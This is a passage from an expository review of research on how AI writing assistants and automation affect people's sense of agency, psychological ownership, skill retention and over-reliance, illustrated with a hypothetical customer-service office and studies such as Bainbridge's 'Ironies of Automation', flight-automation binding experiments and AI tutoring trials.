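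The ChatGPT group's difficulty quoting its essays is more concrete, but quoting tests memory for exact wording, so the result doesn't show that participants failed to understand their arguments. People remember text better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect), so the difficulty is unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote much of the text. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. The search-engine group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, so using outside help did not in itself impair recall.

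Participants who moved from writing alone to using ChatGPT showed better recall and more activity in several brain areas. Kosmyna told Education Week (2025) that the timing of AI help could therefore be very important. Writers who have already worked out what they think may have more reason to question the assistant's suggestions. But these participants were writing on topics they had written about before, and no comparison group returned to a familiar topic with the same tool, so familiarity could explain part of the change.

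## Sense of agency and ownership

A worker who says that version D leaves her in control of her letters could mean that she feels in control, or that she really is. She could also mean that the letters feel like her own work, or that she has to answer for them. These claims involve four different things:

- Sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects.
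- Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whoever owns it legally.
- Actual influence is how much the result would have changed if the person had acted differently.
- Responsibility is having to answer for the result.

A sense of agency, a sense of ownership, influence and responsibility can each be present without the other three. Suppose version E sends its replies at noon, and the "send" button on the worker's screen does nothing. If she happens to press it at noon, she feels that she sent the reply, though it would have gone out anyway. A colleague thinks of one reply as hers because she has looked after the customer for years, although version E wrote and sent it on her day off. Version E learned its style from a third worker's old letters, so she influences every reply without knowing it. Their manager is responsible for a $92 refund that went out while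 the manager was asleep.

In ordinary work the four usually occur together, and people who feel less agency tend to feel less responsible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The people who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. Someone who instructs an AI agent is in much the same position as those who gave the orders. She may feel less responsible for the result, but others can still hold her responsible for it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* notes that people who supervise semi-automated systems can also be held responsible.

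### Measuring agency by perceived time

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt, but people may answer by working out how much control they must have had. The sense of agency is also often a faint background feeling that people don't put into words. Many researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, in which the time between an action and its effect feels shorter than it is.

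*Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes the usual method for measuring intentional binding. A person presses a key, which causes a tone a moment later, and reports when each event happened. In separate trials, the key press and the tone each occur alone. When the press causes the tone, people place the press later and the tone earlier than they do in the separate trials. For example, if someone places the press 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 50 milliseconds too early, an interval of 250 milliseconds seems to last only 180.

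In an early experiment, Haggard and colleagues triggered participants' movements by magnetic stimulation of the brain, and the interval instead seemed longer than it was. This suggested that binding depends on intending the action, and researchers began to use binding as a sign of agency.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used binding to test whether automation weakens the sense of agency. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on its path, it needed a new heading. The computer always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied who did the rest:

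| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After nine trials in one condition, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

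The delay seemed longer and the ratings fell with each step that the computer took over. In the three conditions where the participant pressed the button, the press and the message were the same, but the delay seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer still when the computer had also entered it. Performing the last action therefore doesn't give people the same sense of agency as making the decision. If the same holds in the office, a worker who clicks "approve" on a refund that version E has calculated will feel less agency than one who worked out the amount.

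Berberian and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures and took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. This support is weaker than it looks, because each person's correlation came from only four points, one for each condition, and both measures changed steadily from one condition to the next. Any two measures that do this will correlate strongly, even if they have nothing else in common, so boredom might have correlated with the ratings just as well.

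Attention could also explain some of the result. Participants who chose and entered a heading may have focused less on the passing time than those who only watched, and so judged the delay shorter. Automation also made no measurable difference at the 750-millisecond delay, which is odd because that delay was closest to those in earlier experiments. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs only within a range of delays that depends on the task.

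### What binding measures

Researchers still disagree about whether temporal binding reflects agency. On one view, it occurs whenever people connect a cause with its effect, whether or not anyone intended the cause. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites an experiment in which children showed about as much binding when a machine started the sequence as when they started it themselves. Some experiments with adults have found stronger binding for a person's own actions, but others have not.

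*Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) reviews this dispute. Several studies have found that people with more binding also report more agency, but others have found a weak relationship or none. A 2019 meta-analysis concluded that intention contributes to binding, along with other factors such as how predictable the effect is.

In their own experiments, participants learned by trial and error how long to wait before harvesting a virtual crop. As they learned, binding fell in some conditions and did not reliably change in others, even though people who perform better usually report a stronger sense of control. Binding may therefore measure something narrower than what people mean by feeling in control.

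The dispute does little to weaken the flight experiment's conclusion, because the ratings support it without the binding data. Later studies that used ratings found the same. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people felt less agency as a robot took a larger share of the control. Their sense of agency seems to have fallen mostly in the middle of the range, with little difference between low settings or between high ones.

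The sense of agency also depends on how well a system works. In three experiments reported in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), people felt less agency when a system was more automated but more agency when it was more reliable. A reliable version E might therefore leave a worker feeling as much in control as an erratic version D. That feeling may be accurate, because an assistant that carries out her instructions correctly 95% of the time gives her more influence over the letters than one that does so 70% of the time. But the greater reliability would not give her any more chance to stop the remaining mistakes.

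### Planning, drafting and revising

Sense of agency concerns a person's actions, while psychological ownership concerns the result. Ownership is easier than agency to study in writing experiments, because people can rate how much a finished text feels like their own. Dhillon and colleagues found that ownership fell more with paragraph suggestions than with sentence suggestions, but their assistant helped only while people were composing.

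In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, each either without AI or with AI help in planning, drafting or revising. In the drafting condition, the AI turned the participant's own outline into a complete draft. All three kinds of help lowered participants' sense of ownership. Planning help lowered it least, and drafting help lowered it most, by 1.65 points on the rating scale.

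Participants felt less ownership the more they thought the AI had contributed. In *From Planning to Revision*, people given an AI draft credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas. Those given planning or revision help credited it with 10% to 24% of the text and 11% to 16% of the ideas. Essays with an AI draft were also much better, scoring 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 to 5.85 for the other three groups.

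The 27% may reflect decisions that the participants' own outlines left to the assistant. For example, the outline "apologise, refund the broken lamp" does not specify the amount of the refund. The participants' estimates are also inexact, because they found it hard to separate ideas from wording when the prose was fluent, and may have credited the AI with ideas that were already in their outlines.

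The small effect of planning help is also ambiguous. Participants often ignored the AI's suggestions at that stage or found them redundant, so their essays may have felt like their own because they used little of the help, rather than because planning help is harmless. Someone who adopted the AI's whole plan and then typed every word might feel much less ownership of the essay.

Editing an AI draft doesn't necessarily make it the writer's own. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training page on AI and writing, reports that people in this experiment who edited AI drafts changed them more than others changed their own drafts, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. It adds that the experiment measured ownership with a single question and that the essays had little consequence for participants. A worker who signs her letters might feel more attached to them, or might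 care only about finishing them.

### Writing first or pasting

A March 2026 experiment in *Scientific Reports* used tasks closer to participants' jobs. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Yidan Yin and three colleagues recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Each did a writing task from their field by hand, in collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting an AI response. *Write the bad first draft yourself* reports 269 participants and says those in the collaborative condition wrote a draft by hand before refining it with AI. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

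| Outcome | After pasting, compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|
| Ownership, first task | Nearly 20% lower |
| Confidence in own ability, first task | Nearly 10% lower |
| Meaningfulness of the work, first task | Nearly 10% lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction, first task | Up to 29% higher |
| Satisfaction, second task (no AI) | 21% lower |

People who collaborated with the AI felt about as much ownership as those who wrote by hand. Those who pasted its output were more satisfied but felt less ownership, so a manager who asked only whether staff liked the assistant would miss the loss of ownership. The lower confidence and sense of meaning persisted after the second task, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show how long these effects last.

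These results partly conflict with those of Gero and colleagues, who found that AI help with revision lowered participants' sense of ownership even though they had written the draft themselves. One possible reason is that the experiment with professionals was too small to detect a modest drop. With about 90 people per group, the estimated difference between two groups is uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations either way. The two experiments also used different tasks and questions, and the AI may have rewritten more of the text in one of them.

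Neither experiment shows whether it matters more who writes first or how much each contributes. When people paste an AI response, the AI both writes first and supplies all the words. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people who write supportive messages online, one participant described the work as about half theirs and felt most ownership when they wrote first and the AI strengthened the text. Another felt they were mostly editing the AI's work and would have preferred the AI to edit theirs. The researchers conclude that order may matter more than proportion, but a few interviews can't establish this. Testing it would require an experiment that varies only who writes first and keeps the AI's share of the final text constant.

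Lower ownership can affect what people do later. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which participants either wrote personal goals or retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were better by the researchers' measures, but two weeks later 72.8% of the people who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who retyped the AI's. The difference in ownership accounted for about a third of this effect. A worker needs to stay committed to a plan for handling complaints, but not to a reply about a broken lamp that has already been sent.

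### Longer prompts

A person who lets an assistant write the whole text can still contribute through the prompt. In an earlier experiment, Joshi and Vogel set prompt lengths of between 3 and 150 words for AI-written stories and found that people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, they then tested whether merely making short prompts inconvenient would lead people to write more.

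Twenty-nine people wrote prompts for AI-generated stories using three interfaces. The first was ordinary. The second made anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words hold down the submit button for up to a minute, and the third made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times (203 for a 15-word prompt). The median prompt was 15 words long with the ordinary interface, 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. People felt more ownership of the stories when they used the button or the slider than when they used the ordinary interface.

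The stories also resembled the prompts more closely when the prompts were longer, so people may have felt more ownership because they actually had more influence. A worker who tells version D to "apologise, refund $46 and don't ask for the lamp back" has in effect lowered the degree of automation without changing the assistant.

Effort is another possible explanation, as it was for Dhillon and colleagues' results, because participants also found the two inconvenient interfaces more demanding and frustrating. Everyone also used the ordinary interface first, so some of the increase could come from practice.

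In a second experiment with 30 people, an AI suggested details that participants could add to their prompts. Prompts became even longer with the two inconvenient interfaces, but participants' sense of ownership did not rise further. This fits the idea that ownership comes from thinking of the content rather than from typing more words, but the experiment was small and could have missed a modest increase.

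### When ownership and contribution come apart

In most of these experiments, people who contributed less also felt less ownership, but other factors, such as personalisation, can also change ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance lowered ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points, while personalising the assistance raised it by 0.43. An assistant that imitates a worker's style may make the letters it drafts feel more like hers, even if she contributes no more to them.

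People are also poor judges of how much of an assistant's style remains in a text they have edited. In a study by Baumler and colleagues, summarised in *Write the bad first draft yourself*, 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as apologies and wedding vows, to sound more like themselves. The edited texts moved towards the participants' own style but stayed much closer to the AI's. Yet participants thought these texts sounded as much like them as what they had written unaided.

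People who feel little ownership of a text don't necessarily credit the AI that wrote it. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which an AI wrote entire postcards. Participants felt little ownership of the messages but did not name the AI as the author.

### Feeling in control while following suggestions

The clearest case of people feeling more control than they had comes from an assistant with a low degree of automation. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant suggested how to continue, much like version B. The assistant ran on GPT-3, like the one Dhillon and colleagues used, and the researchers had instructed it to favour one side.

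Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with an AI assistant, replaying the session to help them recall their thoughts. Many said that a suggestion appeared before they had finished a thought, that they asked themselves whether they agreed with it, and that if they kept it, they added their own examples. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant.

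Participants still felt in control, because they could reject or change any suggestion. One denied being influenced at all, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. But a suggestion could influence participants even when they rejected it. Two who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so they ended up writing about a topic it had introduced.

The researchers analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment to see whether suggestions had similar effects on a larger scale. People wrote without AI in 462 of these sessions, and in the rest they had an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of their time judging suggestions.

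People tended to write about the topics the assistant suggested. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text that people typed themselves. For example, if a writer had a 20% chance of bringing up loneliness in her own words, seeing a suggestion about it would raise that chance to about 29%.

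These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because some suggestions followed a topic the writer had already chosen. A writer who has begun a sentence about loneliness, for example, is likely to receive a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The difference between the groups is better evidence. The researchers chose which assistant each writer used, so the writers' own interests can't easily explain why one group wrote so much more about addiction.

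Participants reported feeling in control only in the 19 interviews, so we don't know how many people in the larger sample felt the same way. An assistant without an assigned opinion might also have less effect on what people write, but it would still have to suggest some ideas and not others, and writers can't easily notice the ones it leaves out.

### Felt control as evidence of real control

The writers' sense of control was partly accurate. They could delete any sentence, so they controlled what stayed in the text, but they had much less control over which ideas they considered. They felt in charge without distinguishing between the two. Yan's experiment on permissions showed a similar gap between how much control people felt they had and how many unwanted actions they blocked.

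A worker can be influenced and still be in control. If a colleague points out that the lamp probably broke because of the packaging, and she agrees after thinking about it, she has made a better decision. With an assistant, though, she may not realise where an idea came from, and so may not ask whether it was a good one or consider alternatives. If version B suggests "We're sorry that the courier damaged your lamp", she may then write three careful sentences about couriers. The letter feels like hers because she typed most of it, even though she never considered the packaging.

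Ratings of control therefore seem most accurate when people can see what the machine does. In the flight experiment, participants could see that the computer had chosen the heading, and their ratings fell. Inline suggestions appear while the writer is still thinking, which makes the machine's contribution hard to separate from her own. A high rating is weaker evidence of real control in this case, even though the degree of automation is lower. A worker who gives version D detailed instructions may influence the substance of her letter more than one who accepts a few sentences from version B, yet feel less ownership of it.

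Researchers can measure influence directly by varying what an assistant suggests. Suppose they randomly assign 100 workers to a variant of version B that tends to blame the courier and another 100 to a variant that tends to blame the packaging. If 60 letters from the first group and 25 from the second blame the courier, the choice of assistant changed the explanation in about 35 of every 100 letters, and possibly more if some workers reacted against the suggestions. Both groups could still give the same high rating for control, because each worker sees only the suggestions she received.

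## Skill and the ability to take over

A worker who knows how to answer complaints herself can still do so when version D is unavailable. She may also be better at noticing that a draft is wrong. If the assistant writes all her letters, she may gradually lose both abilities, and a colleague who joined the shop after it adopted the assistant may never develop them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argues that automation can make the human operator's contribution more important while making it harder to provide.

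The argument starts with designers, who automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't handle a situation. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner after taking over. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge warned that automated plants of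 the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

People are bad at monitoring, which is the rest of the operator's job. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster and more accurate than a person, nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable.

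Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

The paper draws on other people's experiments and does not measure how quickly skills fade. It says that human skill is no use when a failure unfolds within seconds, because the response has to be automatic, but that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. The argument therefore applies most strongly when someone has minutes to act, for example a developer whose agent has just broken a live payment system.

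### Awareness, learning and decay

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over from automation that has been doing the work. Three different losses can cause it:

- **Lost awareness:** Version E exchanges ten messages with a customer and then asks the worker to finish. She knows how to handle complaints but not what the assistant has promised.
- **Skill not learned:** A new employee has only ever supervised version E and doesn't know how to work out a refund.
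- **Skill decay:** An employee who calculated refunds for years has forgotten the rules since the assistant took over.

Reading the ten messages is enough for the first worker, but the new employee needs teaching, and the long-serving one probably needs some practice. Even experts can need time to rebuild their awareness. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

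Each loss also requires a different experiment. Researchers can test for lost awareness by interrupting a skilled person mid-task. They have to train beginners with and without automation to find out whether it prevents learning. To test for decay, they have to follow experts who use automation for months or years and compare them with similar experts who keep working by hand. The older laboratory results on returning to manual work probably reflect lost awareness more than decay, because most participants had learned the task only hours earlier. Most of the evidence on language models concerns skills that people fail to learn.

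### Answers and hints in mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

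The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot running on GPT-4 that gave answers when asked, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints and withheld the answer. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without AI |
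|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (answers) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no measurable effect on exam scores. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

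GPT Base is more automated than GPT Tutor because it chooses the answer, while GPT Tutor leaves that to the student. But the two also differed in accuracy. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, whereas GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Students who used GPT Base might have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

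Bastani and colleagues tested this by comparing problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its mistakes greatly lowered practice scores but had little clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The estimates imply that a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points. The margin of error for that figure includes zero, so copying is the more likely explanation, but the analysis can't rule out the chatbot's errors. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which also suggests copying.

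Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided the problem by giving their assistant the correct solutions. In their second experiment, 585 American adults solved 11 fraction problems with or without the assistant, and then three more without it. People who had used AI solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. This was probably because they had missed some practice, or were less willing to make an effort once the assistant disappeared without warning, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how fractions work.

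Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the group | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't prove that hints protect learning. Those who ignored it worked much as the comparison group did, but solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. The assistant is unlikely to explain that difference, which probably reflects the kind of person who declines help. Differences between the people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may also explain part of the gap between them, although the groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand.

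Education researchers distinguish *instrumental* help-seeking, which is asking for just enough help to continue, from *executive* help-seeking, which is asking someone else to complete the step. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), executive help-seeking tends to accompany poorer learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) proposes testing whether it causes the poorer learning by randomly assigning students to receive answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts, all from the same model.

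AI can also take over part of the work without taking away the user's practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which an algorithm chose the next problem for some students, while others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam. The algorithm made a decision that teachers usually make, but the students still had to solve the problems.

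### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill in their own trade. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

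The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner. That difference could be chance, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them. A student in Chen and colleagues' experiment said much the same about Copilot's errors.

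The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
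| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. Spending more time with the assistant didn't in itself help, since the slowest group learned the least. The degree of automation doesn't fully explain the scores either. The four people in the top row and the two in the bottom row all had the AI write their code, but the two in the bottom row then asked questions about it and scored more than twice as high.

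Two people are far too few to establish that this works, and someone who asks good questions may learn faster with any tool. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what the programmers would remember a month later. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning than the chat assistant did. That is plausible because an agent also runs the code and deals with the errors, but this experiment did not test an agent.

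### Endoscopists after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to do, so the degree of automation is fairly low.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before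 the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors or other differences between patients could still have lowered the rate. The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which may have been unusually high that autumn by chance.

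Two other figures in the paper make lost skill a less likely explanation. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%. If the software helps, as most trials suggest, something else may have lowered detection both with and without it, although this smaller difference could be chance. The doctors also kept practising without AI, doing only 18% fewer such examinations than before.

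Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. They use this to dismiss a general trend over time, but it counts equally against skill decay. If AI did cause the drop, a change of habit seems more likely than lost skill. Doctors used to markers on the screen may search less carefully without them, and the researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused.

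A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. The researchers followed one centre for three years after it installed the software in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 examinations from matched groups of patients. Without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that the doctors may have learned from the software. This study was also observational, so it can't establish that they did.

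Doctors in both studies kept doing many examinations without AI, so neither study tests what happens when practice stops almost entirely, the situation Bainbridge described.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Even if AI does weaken a skill, the loss may not matter. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change skill reallocation. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider the change harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent, degraded or misleading.

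In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) compare AI to the calculator, which may have weakened people's arithmetic but freed them for harder problems. They would still protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two positions are compatible.

The comparison with calculators is reasonable for dependable systems. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and most errors come from what the user types, but a language model can get a refund wrong even when the request is clear. Automation may also free people's attention for other work, but someone still has to show that they use it well. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per examination did not rise after the software was introduced.

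Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on what it is for. Suppose a worker handles 40 complaints a day, 230 days a year, and writes one reply a day by hand to stay in practice. If that reply takes six minutes longer than it would with version D, the practice adds 23 hours of work a year. If the assistant is unavailable for one day a year, and an unpractised worker needs ten extra minutes per complaint that day, practice saves less than seven hours. It therefore isn't worth the time as preparation for taking over.

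But the same practice might help her notice mistakes. If 5% of version D's drafts are wrong, she sees about 450 wrong drafts a year. If practice raises the share she catches by 10 percentage points, and each catch saves 100 minutes, it saves 75 hours a year. When an assistant rarely breaks down but is sometimes wrong, the best reason to keep a skill may be to judge the assistant's output rather than to take over its work. The 10 points are an assumption, because nobody has measured how much this kind of practice improves checking.

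### What a person needs to know to judge AI output

Judging a piece of work doesn't require every skill that goes into producing it. The worker can check a refund if she knows that the shop pays only for the broken lamp and knows where to find its price. She doesn't need to type quickly or phrase an apology well.

Shen and Tamkin consider three coding skills especially important: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggests that skill matters, since programming skill, but not experience with agents, was associated with catching an agent's silent errors.

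The harder question is whether people can learn to judge work without having done it. Bainbridge's account suggests that they can't fully, because operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it. The gap in error-finding among Shen and Tamkin's programmers also suggests this. But two of those programmers let the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood it, which is some evidence that people can learn this way. Researchers could test this by training one group of beginners to write code and another to review an agent's code for the same number of hours, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches several months later.

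Expertise in the task may also become less useful as assistants improve. If an assistant calculates better than anyone in the shop, a worker gains little by redoing its sums. She needs to know what the customer is owed in principle, which records could contradict the draft and when a result is strange enough to investigate. Bainbridge expected people who supervise computers to judge the computers' decisions at this more general level, but doubted that they could if the computer had been installed because human judgement was inadequate. An independent check can sometimes avoid this problem. A worker who can't do the arithmetic can still compare the refund with the payment record, if she knows that the record exists and what it should show.

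## Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

A designer can make checking easier by putting the payment record next to version D's draft, so that even a worker who didn't know about the record can compare the refund with it. A designer can also have the worker settle the refund before she sees the draft, change what the assistant tells her about its answer, or leave more of the task to her. All of these designs take more time or are less convenient, and some can make people accept more mistakes.

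### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think before deciding, such as the checklists and pauses doctors use before making a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people form a general opinion of an AI's competence and seldom study each explanation it gives.

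The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

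| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. Yet overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People made to think harder about advice may also reject more good advice.

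Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though clearly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). These people followed wrong advice much less often with forcing (57%, compared with 77%). For everyone else, the drop from 50% to 37% could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people tended to handle the AI's mistakes better when they liked and trusted the system less. A shop that chose its assistant by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the one whose errors staff miss most often.

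The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. In the customer-service office, the worker could decide on the refund first and leave the writing to version D.

Another way to make people think is to explain only part of an answer and let them work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. They report that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

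### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

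People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. This was the only reliable difference in over-reliance. Neither question was clearly better than no question, and asking both did not help further, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. All four groups rated how ready the draft was before any question appeared, which may have made even the group that got no question think.

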